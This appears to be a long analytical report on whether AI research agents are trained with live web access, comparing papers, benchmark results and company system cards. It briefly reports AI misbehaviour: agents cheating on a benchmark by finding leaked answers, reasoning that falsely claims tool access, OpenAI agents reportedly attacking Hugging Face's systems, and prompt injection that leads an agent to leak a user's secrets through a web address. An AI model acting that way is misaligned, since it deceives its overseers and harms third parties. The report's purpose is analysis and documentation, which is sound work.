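This gives web pages a second way to influence the weights. Masking keeps retrieved text out of the loss, but here a false claim on a page could become a criterion, and the model would then get a higher reward for repeating it. Shao and colleagues checked the accuracy of criteria that make specific factual demands. A language model rated 97% of the initial ones and all of the later ones as factual, compared with 94% of those written without search. This suggests search made the rubrics more accurate overall, although a language model's rating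 is weaker evidence than a human check, and nobody had planted misleading pages to test the system.

Live access can also fail without stopping a run. The developers report that the model kept improving during extended training even though a tool consistently returned errors. A list of tools shows what the agent could try to use, which during such a fault is more than it could reach.

### Tongyi DeepResearch: an offline test bed for live training

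The mixed design in *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* uses three kinds of environment at different points in training. It works roughly like this:

1. The developers start with mid-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of many synthetic agent examples. For some of these, a model receives a task and descriptions of the tools but no responses from them, so it writes out an attempt from what it already knows. Other examples come from simulated environments.
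2. They fine-tune the model on complete attempts by other open models, with the tools' responses included.
3. They build an offline copy of the search task from a 2024 Wikipedia database, with local retrieval tools and questions written to suit it. They use it to try out RL algorithms and settings.
4. They run the final RL with live tools, including Google search and a page reader that uses Jina.
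5. They average the weights of several trained variants to produce the released model.

The Tongyi team give two main reasons for not using the live web throughout. Each API call costs money, and the web keeps changing, so the training data shifts while the model is learning from it. Limits on queries per second had also slowed their early experiments and made them less reliable.

The offline copy also makes faults easier to diagnose. If the average reward drops during a live run, the search provider may have started returning poor results, or the new algorithm may be bad. Running the same algorithm against an unchanging copy of Wikipedia rules out the first explanation. The developers report that the reward curve from the offline run closely matched the one from the live run. That is good evidence that offline runs could predict whether training would be stable. It doesn't show that the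 two models learned the same things, because the questions differed and a rising reward is weak evidence of how well an agent copes with unfamiliar websites.

They moved to live tools for the final run because a local copy covers only part of the web, and an agent trained on that copy may do less well outside it. They also list "exploration risks" as a drawback of the real environment, but don't explain them.

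The report establishes that the final RL used live tools, but it leaves the role of the offline runs unclear. It says the team deploys "verified optimal policies" to the real environment. In RL, a policy usually means the model itself, so the final run could have started from weights trained on Wikipedia. But the surrounding text is about testing strategies and algorithms, which suggests that the team carried over only the settings. The averaging step adds to the uncertainty because the report doesn't say which environment each variant trained in.

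The team placed a management layer between the model and the live tools. It limits the request rate, caches results, retries after a timeout and switches to a backup source if the usual one fails. The report calls this layer a "unified sandbox", though it manages tool calls rather than isolating a computer. The report also describes the interface it gives the agent as "deterministic". The cache returns the same result for a repeated query, but a backup search service may rank pages differently, and the web can still change between queries. Because of the backup, at least one additional service could have received the agent's queries.

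The report doesn't make clear whether two of the five tools could access the web during RL. The Python tool runs code in a "secure and isolated manner", but the report doesn't say whether that code can make outbound connections. The file parser reads documents, audio and video. The agent's instructions describe it as handling local files that a user has uploaded, but the appendix says that it accepts files "from local or URL sources". If the appendix describes the tool used in RL, the agent had a way to download material besides the page reader.

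Published batch sizes would not be enough to estimate the traffic either. Before RL, the team ran the fine-tuned model several times on every question in a large pool and discarded those it always or never solved. During RL, a separate process kept running newer versions of the model on the whole pool to find replacements. These attempts presumably used the same tools, but a count of training rollouts would not include them.

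The public code doesn't establish who received the requests. According to a footnote, the original system relied on several internal APIs, and the repository contains open substitutes for them. The developers say extensive testing showed that the substitutes reproduce their results. But an API key in the setup instructions only identifies a service that a new user will contact, and the training run may not have contacted that service.

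### Using the web only to make training data

*Fathom-DeepResearch* also describes Fathom-Synthesizer-4B, a model whose training used the web only indirectly. Fathom-Synthesizer-4B turns the search model's records into a report with citations. It has no search tool and cites only pages that the search model has opened.

To train the smaller model, Singh and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of 2,500 questions with records of searches for them. GPT-5 wrote a plan and a report for each question, and the smaller model learned to reproduce them through supervised fine-tuning. This training needed no web access because the records already contained the pages. Only the other of Fathom-DeepResearch's two models was trained on the live web.

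Preference tuning is harder to classify. Shao and colleagues tested a version of WebThinker with DPO in its name, and they say that its developers trained it with DPO, as OffSeeker's developers did. It is again unclear what supplied the search results in the attempts that DPO compared.

*WebThinker* (2025) describes a search engine API and Crawl4AI as the agent's tools at inference. If the developers used the same tools to make the preference pairs, the model had live access while generating training data, though not during the updates. The list of inference tools doesn't show whether they did. One tool is called the "Link & Button Clicking Tool". According to its description, it typically calls a web crawler to fetch page content, so the name isn't evidence that the agent could submit forms.

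### SFR-DeepResearch and the limits of a local toolbox

Salesforce's agents can search the web, read pages and run Python. Nguyen and colleagues call the toolbox "completely local" apart from the search API, meaning that the tools run on their own machines rather than on a hosted service such as E2B, which rents out code sandboxes. The page reader still downloads live pages, so websites received requests from Salesforce's machines.

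The developers deliberately kept the tools simple so that the agent would have to work to find information. The page reader strips out all links, so the developers say the agent can discover new addresses only through the search engine. Browsing is therefore narrower than in WebGPT, which could follow links from page to page. It is also wider in one respect, because the agent writes the address itself, as DeepResearcher does, and the paper describes no check against the search results.

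Of the four projects in the table, only this one has a paper that mentions blocked sites. During training and evaluation, the agent received the message "Unavailable" when it tried to open huggingface.co or certain other domains. Hugging Face hosts many AI datasets, including test questions with their answers, which the developers wanted to stop the agent from finding. The paper doesn't list all the blocked domains or specify whether they still appeared in search results, where a short extract could reveal an answer without the agent opening the page.

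It is less clear whether the agent's code could use the network. According to the paper, the Python tool can't access the command line, install packages or use the file system, and it blocks imports of certain modules, including `socket` and `ssl`. Python programs normally need `socket` to open a network connection and `ssl` to encrypt one, so the developers evidently meant to prevent network use, or at least make it difficult.

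The list of forbidden modules suggests an intention to prevent web access, but without the code, we can't tell whether it worked. Other Python packages can download pages, and they load `socket` internally. If the tool refuses the import wherever it occurs, those packages fail too. If it only checks the code that the agent wrote for forbidden names, they might still work unless they are also on the list, which ends in "etc." The code runs on a local machine, and the machines that run the other tools need an internet connection to fetch pages. A rule blocking all outgoing traffic from the Python process would be much stronger evidence that the agent's code had no web access than a list of modules.

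The choice of RL algorithm also affected how often the agent used its tools. Nguyen and colleagues divide each rollout's advantage by its number of steps, T:

A = (r − mean) / (std × T)

Without the division, a failed 40-step rollout contributes ten times as many steps to the update as a failed four-step rollout, each with the same advantage. When the developers trained without it, long rollouts dominated training. Tool use rose rapidly while the reward fell, and the agent began repeating the same calls. With the division, tool use grew more slowly and performance improved.

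The cache made this failure less serious for outside services, because repeated identical calls would not have reached them. Fathom's penalty for redundant calls also covers reworded queries, because GPT-4.1 can detect that they repeat the same search.

### What the papers report and what they leave out

All four papers in the table describe the search tool and how the agent read pages, but two leave some doubt about which company supplied the search results. Three mention a cache. Only two give a limit on tool calls that clearly applies to training. One mentions blocked sites. Neither of the two projects with a Python tool states whether a network rule blocked outgoing connections. None of the papers reports how many requests its run sent to search companies or websites, or what the searches cost.

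The papers mostly report what affects the agent's performance or the speed of training. They describe a cache because it saves time and money, and SFR's blocklist because finding published answers would have made SFR's test scores meaningless. The effect on website owners changes neither performance nor training speed, and none of the four accounts of training covers robots.txt or whether the software identified itself to the sites it visited.

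Counts and prices come mainly from teams that recommend an offline alternative, such as Sun and colleagues and Qu and colleagues. These teams report the costs they avoided, so their figures don't show what the live runs in the table spent.

Readers often can't fill the gaps from the code either. Shao and colleagues compare seven trained research agents, including their own, and list public training code for only three: Search-R1, ASearcher and DR Tulu. They list only evaluation code for Tongyi DeepResearch, WebThinker and WebExplorer, and neither kind for SFR-DeepResearch.

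Some of the missing information probably exists already. The three teams that used a cache had at least a partial record of what their agents requested, because a cache has to store each query or address with its result. Counting the entries by website would show where most of the requests went without revealing the training questions or any page's text.

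## Whether training on the live web produces better agents

Developers put up with rate limits, blocked pages and search fees mainly because they expect live training to produce a better agent. Zheng and colleagues make this claim most strongly, calling real-world training "not merely an implementation detail but a fundamental requirement" for robust research agents. Several live-trained agents do score higher in published comparisons, but most of these comparisons also vary the questions, the starting model, the algorithm or the search tool used in the test. The few that vary little else show small or mixed effects.

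### DeepResearcher against agents trained on Wikipedia

Zheng and colleagues compared DeepResearcher with two agents trained by RL on local copies of Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct.

| Question set | Search-R1-base, tested on local Wikipedia | R1-Searcher, tested on live search | DeepResearcher, tested on live search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.0 | 52.3 | 61.9 |
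| TriviaQA | 76.2 | 79.1 | 85.0 |
| HotpotQA | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 47.9 | 65.8 | 66.6 |
| MuSiQue | 27.5 | 25.6 | 29.3 |
| Bamboogle | 57.6 | 65.6 | 72.8 |
| PopQA | 47.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 |

DeepResearcher has the highest score in every row, but it leads Search-R1 by less than two points on Natural Questions (about ten questions out of 512) and HotpotQA (about seven). Search-R1 has the higher F1 on both datasets, even though DeepResearcher, not Search-R1, was trained with F1 as its reward.

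The argument for live training rests mostly on Bamboogle, because some of its answers lie outside Wikipedia. Search-R1 could search only Wikipedia during this test. Zheng and colleagues also tested Search-o1, an agent that relies on prompts instead of search training. It scored 38.4% on Bamboogle with local retrieval and 53.6% when it could search the web and open pages. This 15.2-point difference equals DeepResearcher's lead over Search-R1, so web access during the test could account for the whole lead.

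R1-Searcher also used live search, so comparing it with DeepResearcher seems fairer, but it could search only English Wikipedia. DeepResearcher could search any site and choose which pages to open. The gap between their scores is nine questions out of 125, or 7.2 points. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.8 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

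### The Pokee AI study

Wan and colleagues at Pokee AI posted their study in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026. They tested open 7-billion-parameter agents on the same 1,176 questions, drawn from ten sets. Each agent attempted every question four times, and Gemini-2.5-Flash judged the answers.

| Agent | Search during RL, as Wan and colleagues classify it | Average % correct |
|---|---|---|
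| ZeroSearch | Simulated | 18.76 |
| R1-Searcher | Local Wikipedia | 40.78 |
| Search-R1 | Local Wikipedia | 50.87 |
| DeepResearcher | Live | 56.64 |
| ASearcher | Live | 57.57 |
| Pokee AI's base agent | Live | 61.40 |
| WebSailor | Live | 66.8 |
| Pokee AI's best agent | Live | 71.07 |

The live-trained agents all have higher averages than the rest, and Wan and colleagues conclude that live search during training substantially improves performance. The same table shows that other choices matter too. Both of Pokee AI's agents trained with live Serper results and the same page reader, but the best agent scored 9.7 points higher than the base agent. That gap is larger than the 5.8 points between Search-R1 and DeepResearcher.

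Four changes produced that improvement. A language model's judgment replaced F1 as the reward. The developers filtered out poor questions and selected the rest by difficulty, after adding harder ones. At test time, the agent could recover from a malformed tool call instead of failing at once, which added about 1.2 points. They also replaced GRPO with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others on the same question:

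Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(rewards of the other rollouts)

If two of five rollouts succeed, RLOO gives each success an advantage of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 and each failure 0 − 2/4 = −0.5. Wan and colleagues attribute RLOO's benefit mainly to fresh data. Their RLOO runs always trained on rollouts from the current model, whereas their GRPO runs could use rollouts from a version several updates old.

They acknowledge that such differences make it hard to explain the gaps between their base agent and the other live-trained agents. Such differences also complicate the comparison between live and offline training. For example, WebSailor used carefully constructed synthetic questions, and ASearcher used an asynchronous training method that relies more on old rollouts.

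DeepResearcher had 34 updates and the base agent had 320, but the difference in their total number of rollouts was much smaller. With 64 questions per update and eight rollouts per question, the base agent's run would have had about 164,000 rollouts, compared with DeepResearcher's 139,000. The main difference was that the base agent updated its weights more often, using smaller batches.

Scores on individual sets are also less consistent than the averages. On GAIA, Search-R1 scored 18.7% and the live-trained ASearcher 16.9%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, Search-R1 scored 11.1% and DeepResearcher 10.2%. DeepResearcher's lead over Search-R1 on Bamboogle was 15.2 points in the earlier test, but only 3.0 after Wan and colleagues removed faulty questions. If live training mainly helped with information outside Wikipedia, its advantage should be clearest on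 sets like these.

### Agents trained offline and tested live

In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a fictional world. Their software generates about 3,600 fictional people, places and organisations, links them to one another, and uses a language model to write a Wikipedia-style page for each. It then tries 15 search queries for every link and keeps the link only if at least five find the right page, so an agent can find every fact it needs by searching. The links supply about 41,000 questions, some requiring up to 12 steps.

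Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of live search but objected to ordinary stored copies of web content. If a copy of Wikipedia disagrees with a question's reference answer, the reward can penalise an agent for reasoning correctly. A fictional world removes that conflict and prevents the model from answering from memory.

They trained the agent with GRPO and an F1 reward, starting with questions about simple chains of facts and later adding questions that combine several chains. The table compares the agent with two versions of ASearcher, and all three models have 7 billion parameters. xbench-DeepSearch is a set of difficult web research questions. Its column and the GAIA column count a question as correct if any of four attempts succeeded.

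| Agent | Search during RL | Seven standard sets, local Wikipedia | GAIA, live search | xbench-DeepSearch, live search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | Local | 56.61 | 26.21 | 43.00 |
| ASearcher | Live | 54.64 | 38.83 | 32.00 |
| SearchGym agent | Fictional pages | 58.56 | 42.72 | 49.00 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 10.6% over the live-trained ASearcher. However, seven of the nine test sets in that average used local Wikipedia, and more than a third of the gain comes from xbench-DeepSearch. The lead on GAIA is four questions out of 103. Zhang and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, which would inflate the scores if they used test questions to choose it.

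Still, the result is strong evidence that an agent can learn useful search skills without seeing a real web page during RL. The agent's performance also depended heavily on the rest of the training. Without the second stage of harder questions, its GAIA score was 28.16%. When Zhang and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned model instead of the base model, the average on the seven standard sets fell from 58.56% to 46.51%. Both differences are larger than most of the gaps that other teams attribute to live access.

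Zhang and colleagues' tests also cast doubt on ZeroSearch's very low average in the Pokee AI study by Wan and colleagues. On the same seven sets, the best Search-R1 version led ZeroSearch by about 13 points in Zhang and colleagues' tests, compared with about 46 in the Pokee AI study. The two teams used different judges and may have used different model versions, but such a large discrepancy suggests that ZeroSearch worked much better with one test setup than the other.

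Coelho and colleagues trained agents on the stored ClueWeb22 crawl, a setup closer to the usual alternative to live search, and tested them with live Serper results. The agents had no separate tool for opening pages because the search tool returned text passages directly. The training method returns a question to the pool if all attempts at it succeed or all fail, because the model may learn from it later.

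The resulting agents averaged 66.0% with 1.7 billion parameters and 71.3% with 4 billion on the seven standard sets, compared with 66.3% for the live-trained ASearcher, which has 7 billion. On GAIA, the two offline agents scored 21.4% and 24.8%, and ASearcher scored 22.3%. The agents trained with offline RL therefore matched a larger live-trained agent, but the models had different starting points. Qwen3-4B already averaged 59.8% with live search before this training, close to the 61.8% listed for DeepResearcher.

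The DeepResearcher comparison is weaker than it looks. Coelho and colleagues say they took the scores for DeepResearcher, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher from a previous paper with a matching evaluation. But all 21 scores are identical to those in Zheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, where GPT-4o-mini was the judge and Search-R1 searched local Wikipedia. Coelho and colleagues judged their own agents with GPT-4.1-mini and gave them live search. The ASearcher comparison is better because they ran ASearcher themselves under similar conditions.

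Qu and colleagues tested a larger local environment, with about 32 million real pages. Their 4-billion-parameter agent scored 71.3% on GAIA and 78.0% on xbench-DeepSearch with live tools. They list 70.9% and 75.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model whose final RL stage used the live web. On BrowseComp, which requires especially persistent searching, the smaller agent scored 27.5% and Tongyi scored 43.4%. That gap could be due to model size, live training, or the smaller context window that Qu and colleagues used for this test.

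One objection to Qu and colleagues' approach is that the stored pages never change. *MetaResearcher* (2026) argues that agents trained in a frozen world "never learn to handle" changing facts and conflicts between sources. The objection is sound for changing facts, but stored pages can still contradict one another, and Qu and colleagues included questions that require checking several sources. Live access doesn't guarantee practice with changing facts either, since DeepResearcher excluded time-sensitive questions from its training data.

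### Comparisons that change only the search source

The two *ProMMSearchAgent* runs test this much more directly. Both trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, one with a 2025 copy of Wikipedia and the other with live Google results, and all other settings were identical. After one pass through the training questions, the model trained with the Wikipedia copy averaged 48.83% over five test sets, and the model trained with live results averaged 1.88 points higher.

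That small gain may not be reliable. The developers report no repeated training runs for this comparison. The average also weights every test set equally, and one has only 171 questions, so a difference of 16 answers on that set would be enough to produce the entire gain. Both versions used stored results for image search, so neither trained with all of its tools live.

The reward may also have reduced the effect of the search source, because one-fifth of it depended on whether the model correctly decided to search, regardless of what the search returned. A corpus that lacks the necessary facts might do more harm to an agent rewarded only for its final answer.

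Even if the gain is real, more local training could outweigh it. The main agent trained on the questions twice using local search and averaged about 53% on the same five sets, compared with 50.7% for the live version after one pass. Local tool calls were about 13 times as fast, so two local passes would still have involved far less waiting for tools than one live pass.

In another test, the developers kept the agent's queries the same and changed only the results it received. On 246 questions, it answered 64.1% correctly with live results and 56.1% with local ones. They take this as proof that the agent learned to search without depending on a particular search engine. A simpler explanation is that Google returned better evidence. In either case, live search during the test made more difference than live search during training.

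In Sun and colleagues' ZeroSearch experiments, training with live Google gave no clear advantage over training with a simulator. The experiments used short questions, so they provide little evidence about long research tasks.

The SearchGym comparison of two ASearcher versions has no clear winner either. The live-trained version answered 13 more GAIA questions, but the locally trained one scored 11 percentage points higher on xbench-DeepSearch. The locally trained version also scored two points higher on the standard sets, where testing was local, which gave it an advantage. *SearchGym* does not establish whether the versions shared the same questions, settings and amount of training. In the live tests, the live-trained version opened only 0.07 pages per question, so it relied almost entirely on search results.

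### An experiment that could settle the question

A convincing experiment would start every agent from the same weights and give them the same questions, reward, algorithm and number of rollouts. One group would train on live search and page reading. The other would train on a broad web crawl made just before training, using tools that return results in the same format. If the second group had only Wikipedia, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of live access from the effect of a larger collection.

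The researchers would then test every agent in both environments. If S(a, b) is the score after training in environment a and testing in environment b, the gain that matters for a live product is:

S(live, live) − S(fixed, live)

The corresponding difference on the stored crawl, S(live, fixed) − S(fixed, fixed), helps explain the gain. If live training improves both scores, it probably taught the agent to search better in general. If it improves only the live-web score, the agent has more likely adapted to the live web's results and faults.

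A third group could train on the stored crawl with added timeouts, blocked pages and changing search rankings. If its agents matched the live-trained ones, developers could get the benefits of training with faults without sending requests to real sites. The test questions should include stable facts, events after the crawl and topics on which sources disagree, with a separate score for each.

The test also has to be large enough. At around 50% accuracy, detecting a two-point difference takes about 5,000 questions if the samples are independent and the difference must be twice its standard error. Giving both agents the same questions would probably reduce that number. Each group also needs several training runs, because testing one pair of agents repeatedly doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

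The live searches would not be prohibitively expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a run with 30,000 questions, eight rollouts per question and three searches per rollout would make 720,000 search calls and cost more than $500. Searches for three such runs would cost more than $1,500, with page reading and computing extra. Because local training is faster, researchers should compare agents given equal time or money as well as equal numbers of rollouts.

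### Choosing a training environment

The choice depends first on what the agent has to learn.

| Task or skill | Suitable training environment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions with stable answers | Fixed corpus | The direct comparisons show little or no gain from live search |
| Long searches across many sites | Large stored crawl that includes pages relevant to the questions | Agents trained this way have done well with live tools |
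| Recent events and changing pages | Live search, or a corpus that developers update often | An old copy lacks the facts, though the reference answers also need updating |
| Timeouts, blocked pages and poor rankings | Stored crawl with simulated faults, then live practice if needed | Developers can repeat the faults without burdening real sites |
| Forms, logins and purchases | Private copy of a site | Repeated attempts on a real site could change accounts or place orders |

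Offline training saves the most money on large runs. *MM-DeepResearch* cites the many rollouts that GRPO requires as a reason for building an offline search engine. Attempts made before training can cost even more. Wan and colleagues sampled 256 attempts per question to select questions of suitable difficulty. If they did this for the roughly 11,900 questions left after cleaning, they made about three million attempts, almost 19 times as many as in a full training run. Running those attempts against stored pages would avoid a great deal of web traffic, even if the final RL stage used live search.

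For a small run, paying a few hundred dollars in search fees may be easier than building a good corpus. Live search is also useful when developers don't yet know which pages their agent will need. But they would find it harder to repeat the run or work out why a score changed, because the search results may have changed too.

Network exposure is a reason to start training offline, even when developers can afford live access. They can train on stored pages, test the agent on the live web and examine its failures before deciding whether live training justifies the extra access. If the agent fails because the corpus lacks relevant pages, adding those pages may be enough. If it still handles changing results or site errors badly after practising on simulated ones, a short live phase is easier to justify. Developers can limit the tools and the number of requests in that phase, and a matching run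 with local search would show whether live access helped.

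## What companies say about training their research agents

Open projects usually publish enough to show what kind of search tool a training run used, and sometimes enough to estimate its traffic. Commercial developers rarely release training code or batch sizes, so readers have to rely on launch posts, interviews and system cards, which are developers' published reports on a model's training, testing and safeguards. For OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the clearest evidence of live web access during RL comes from a podcast, although a system card would be the natural place to describe network exposure.

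### OpenAI's deep research

OpenAI added deep research to ChatGPT in February 2025. The agent spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web and then writes a report with citations. It runs on an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model that the company optimised for browsing.

OpenAI says in its launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), that it trained the agent with "end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks". "End-to-end" describes the training method, not the type of web access. Josh Tobin, one of the product's leads, describes the alternative in *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, a podcast interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. In that approach, a person designs the sequence of steps and a language model makes decisions at certain points. OpenAI instead let the model choose its own steps and optimised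 for the final result. A developer can use this method with either stored or live pages.

Three weeks later, OpenAI gave more detail in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025). Through RL, the model learned to search, click, scroll, interpret files, run Python in a sandbox and combine information from many websites. The training tasks came from "new browsing datasets". Some had definite answers, while others were open-ended and had rubrics. OpenAI graded the responses with a model that reasons before giving its verdict. That model was probably OpenAI's own, in which case grading didn't require sending answers to another company.

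Neither passage states whether the browser loaded live websites or saved copies when the model clicked a link during training. A browsing dataset could be a list of questions and answers for use with the live web, or it could include saved pages. The listed skills don't show which was used, because a model can also search, click and scroll through a stored crawl.

OpenAI comes closer to an answer in the launch post, where it writes that the model learned to plan its research and change course, "reacting to real-time information where necessary". But a model could learn to handle surprising results on stored pages and then use that skill on live ones. Search-R1 also uses the phrase "real-time retrieval", though its agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

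The interview contains a stronger hint. Isa Fulford, who started the project with a colleague, says no hand-written program could match the flexibility the model gains in training, "where it's actually reacting to live web information". The quoted clause most naturally describes training, but she was speaking off the cuff and had begun the sentence by talking about research in general, so she may have meant the finished agent.

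OpenAI does not say that deep research had live web access during RL, but it probably did. Fulford's remark suggests this, OpenAI had trained WebGPT on the live web in 2021, and some of the deep research team later trained ChatGPT agent on the live web in 2025. None of this evidence would be enough alone, and even together it doesn't show what share of the rollouts used live access or who supplied the search results.

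### ChatGPT agent and its virtual machines

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It combines deep research with Operator, an earlier agent that uses a visual browser to fill in forms and buy things. ChatGPT agent uses a text browser, a visual browser and a terminal, all inside one virtual machine.

Three members of the ChatGPT agent team discuss its training in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. Edward Sun says they used RL, gave the model all its tools in the same VM, and rewarded it for completing hard tasks efficiently and correctly. Asked what was hardest about the training, Sun says the team had to run "hundreds of thousands of virtual machines" simultaneously, and that "they all visit the internet". Casey Chu, who came from the Operator team, adds that training breaks on real websites: "as soon as you're hitting a real website,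 the website's down".

These remarks count as a stated answer because both are about training, the developers made them, and Sun had already identified the method as RL. But they were spoken, so the details are less reliable than they would be in a technical report.

The number of machines is especially uncertain. Chu says "thousands of VMs, maybe", and the interviewer's introduction also gives a figure in the thousands. Sun could be describing a larger run, or "hundreds of thousands" may be a transcription error for "hundreds or thousands". The difference greatly affects the load on websites. If each machine opened a page every ten seconds, 2,000 machines would open 200 pages a second and 200,000 machines would open 20,000. For comparison, DeepResearcher started 4,096 rollouts at a time.

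A visual browser also creates more traffic per page than the text tools in most open projects, because it downloads images and scripts, and the scripts can send further requests when they run. Sun gives the example of a restaurant's available tables, which often appear only in a browser that runs JavaScript. Opening such a page may therefore send data to the site even if the agent never submits a form.

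Chu's remark about websites being down shows that training contacted real sites, but doesn't establish that it took any of them offline. A site might have been unreliable already, or the training traffic might have overloaded it. Chu mentions capacity limits and load testing in the same sentence but doesn't specify whose capacity he means.

Chu also says the team gave the model its tools and would "lock it in the room" to experiment. He means that nobody told the model which tool to use when. Sun says the VMs visited the internet, so the phrase isn't evidence of network isolation.

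Fulford says in the same interview that RL is very data-efficient, so the team could use a small set of carefully chosen tasks. A small set can still generate a lot of web traffic, because a developer can run many rollouts on each task.

The biggest gap in these accounts is how agents are trained to take actions with lasting effects. Fulford calls deep research "read only" but says ChatGPT agent can act on outside systems. She imagines a model that buys a hundred versions of a product to make sure the user is satisfied. The team specifically trained the agent on tasks such as booking flights and buying things, but doesn't explain how the agent practised completing a booking or purchase. The team could have used copies of shops, test accounts on real sites, or tasks that stopped before payment.

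OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company trained the model to ask the user before finalising a purchase or sending an email, so some rollouts could have ended with that question. A model early in training wouldn't ask reliably, though. Even the finished model asked in only 91.0% of relevant cases in OpenAI's main test, a figure the company considers an underestimate. In a separate test limited to financial transactions, it asked every time.

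### Safeguards in the finished product

OpenAI gives much more detail about how it protects users of the finished agents than about how it trained them. The same protections may not have been in place during training, so the last column of the table covers only what the descriptions of the safeguards reveal about training.

| Safeguard | Purpose in the product | Evidence about training |
|---|---|---|
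| Deep research can't construct or open arbitrary web addresses | Stops it from sending private data inside an address | None |
| Deep research's Python tool has no internet access | Prevents its code from contacting outside systems | OpenAI mentions a sandbox in training, but not its connection |
| Deep research has a blocklist | Protects privacy and limits harmful content | None |
| ChatGPT agent's terminal can make only certain GET requests | Limits the damage from malicious web pages | None; OpenAI describes the limit as applying "at launch" |
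| ChatGPT agent asks before important actions | Lets a user catch mistakes | OpenAI trained the model to ask, but doesn't explain who or what replied |
| ChatGPT agent can't visit certain sites | Prevents harmful or illicit use | None |

The limit on web addresses protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read. For example, the instructions could direct the agent to open an address containing the user's password or API key, which would send the secret to whoever runs the site. OpenAI had less reason to impose the limit during training, when there is normally no user whose secrets need protecting. It may have done so anyway, because a model usually performs best with the tools it trained on, but this is a reasonable guess and is not documented.

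The evidence about Python is better. OpenAI writes in the system card's account of training that the model learned to use Python "in a sandboxed setting". A sandbox can have an internet connection, so that phrase alone doesn't show that the code ran offline. In the section on risks, however, OpenAI states that the Python tool has no internet access and runs in the same sandbox as GPT-4o's. We can infer that the agent's code was also offline during training, assuming training used that sandbox too.

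OpenAI describes some safeguards only for tests. It blocked several websites when it tested deep research on GAIA, because the answers had leaked online. Its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a stricter check for Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI blocked sites the model had previously used to cheat, and a second model examined everything the tools returned. Any attempt this monitor found suspicious counted as wrong. The same check would be valuable in RL, where rewarding a copied answer would teach the model to look for answers to copy.

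User confirmations and "Watch Mode" are even harder to carry over to training, because both need someone at the screen and no customer watches a training rollout. Watch Mode pauses the agent in sensitive contexts, such as a logged-in bank account, if the user stops paying attention.

A restriction on one tool may also be a poor guide to what the whole machine can do. ChatGPT agent's browser and terminal share files, so the agent can download something in the browser and process it in the terminal. It can also type the terminal's output into a web form. Even if the same GET limit had applied in training, it would not have cut the terminal off from the web.

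The model that browses during training also differs from the one that OpenAI releases. OpenAI tested deep research with and without its additional safety training. In one set of attacks involving images, the version without it followed the injected instruction in 5 of 27 cases, compared with 1 of 38 for the released version. Text attacks succeeded 1.5% to 4% of the time before this training and almost never afterwards. The order of training is unclear, but if OpenAI added the safety training late, the more vulnerable model did most of the practice browsing. Even if it came earlier, a safeguard learned in training can't have fully protected the model while it was still learning.

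Asking the agent about its access wouldn't help much. People OpenAI invited to test deep research found cases in which its written reasoning included false claims of access to tools.

Outside reviewers have also found little documentation. The AI Agent Index, an MIT catalogue of what developers document about their agents, describes the product's hosted virtual computer in its entry *ChatGPT Agent*. Under "web conduct", the reviewers found nothing specific to ChatGPT agent and assumed it behaves similarly to ChatGPT.

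### OpenAI's other system cards

OpenAI describes training more briefly in its other system cards. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes Operator as combining GPT-4o's vision with "advanced reasoning through reinforcement learning". It mentions screenshots, buttons and menus but does not identify the sites the model practised on. Whether Operator trained on real sites matters more than it would for a read-only agent, because Operator can order groceries and book tickets.

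The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has one paragraph on data and another on RL. In the data paragraph, OpenAI lists information "publicly available on the internet" among its sources. This describes the contents of the datasets and would be true even if the model never accessed the live web during RL. In the RL paragraph, OpenAI says the model learns to think before answering, try different strategies and recognise mistakes, but doesn't mention search or any other tool.

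The corresponding section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats most of the RL paragraph but shortens the one on data, dropping the list of sources. OpenAI's training section for deep research in early 2025 was more informative than the equivalent section for its flagship model 18 months later, possibly in part because deep research was a specialised agent, while Astra is a general model for which search is one of many skills.

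In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that it introduced "strict controls for training and evaluations" after its own agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The controls include stricter isolation and monitoring of full trajectories, with alerts to people who can stop the work. They cover all "tool-using inference" with Astra models. RL rollouts with search involve tool-using inference, so the monitoring probably covered them once it was in place.

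From this we can infer whether anyone reviewed the rollouts, at least late in Astra's development, but not whether those rollouts could reach the live web. "Stricter isolation" could mean no connection, or a monitored connection to fewer destinations.

### Google and Moonshot AI

Google released its Gemini Deep Research agent to developers in December 2025. The announcement, *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, credits "multi-step reinforcement learning for search" for the agent's ability to navigate complex information, but doesn't identify what returned the search results during training.

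Google writes on the product's page that it trained Gemini models to break a question into parts and research them, using tools such as search and web browsing. This passage, too, presents the tools as part of what the model can do. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) introduces newer agents that work "across the web or custom sources", which also describes use.

Google is also unusual because it owns a search engine. Google Search answers queries from an existing index, so a Gemini model in training could get current results without its queries leaving Google's network. This would still count as live web access because the queries go to a real search engine. Other websites would receive traffic only if the agent opened their pages, and Google might already have recent copies of many of those. For Google, it is therefore more useful to ask whether rollouts fetched pages from other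 people's sites than whether search was live.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi-Researcher in June 2025. *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes the agent as "trained entirely through end-to-end agentic reinforcement learning". The company credits RL for almost all of the rise in the agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.6% to 26.9%. "Agentic" means that the model acted over many steps, which it could do in a stored collection without live web access.

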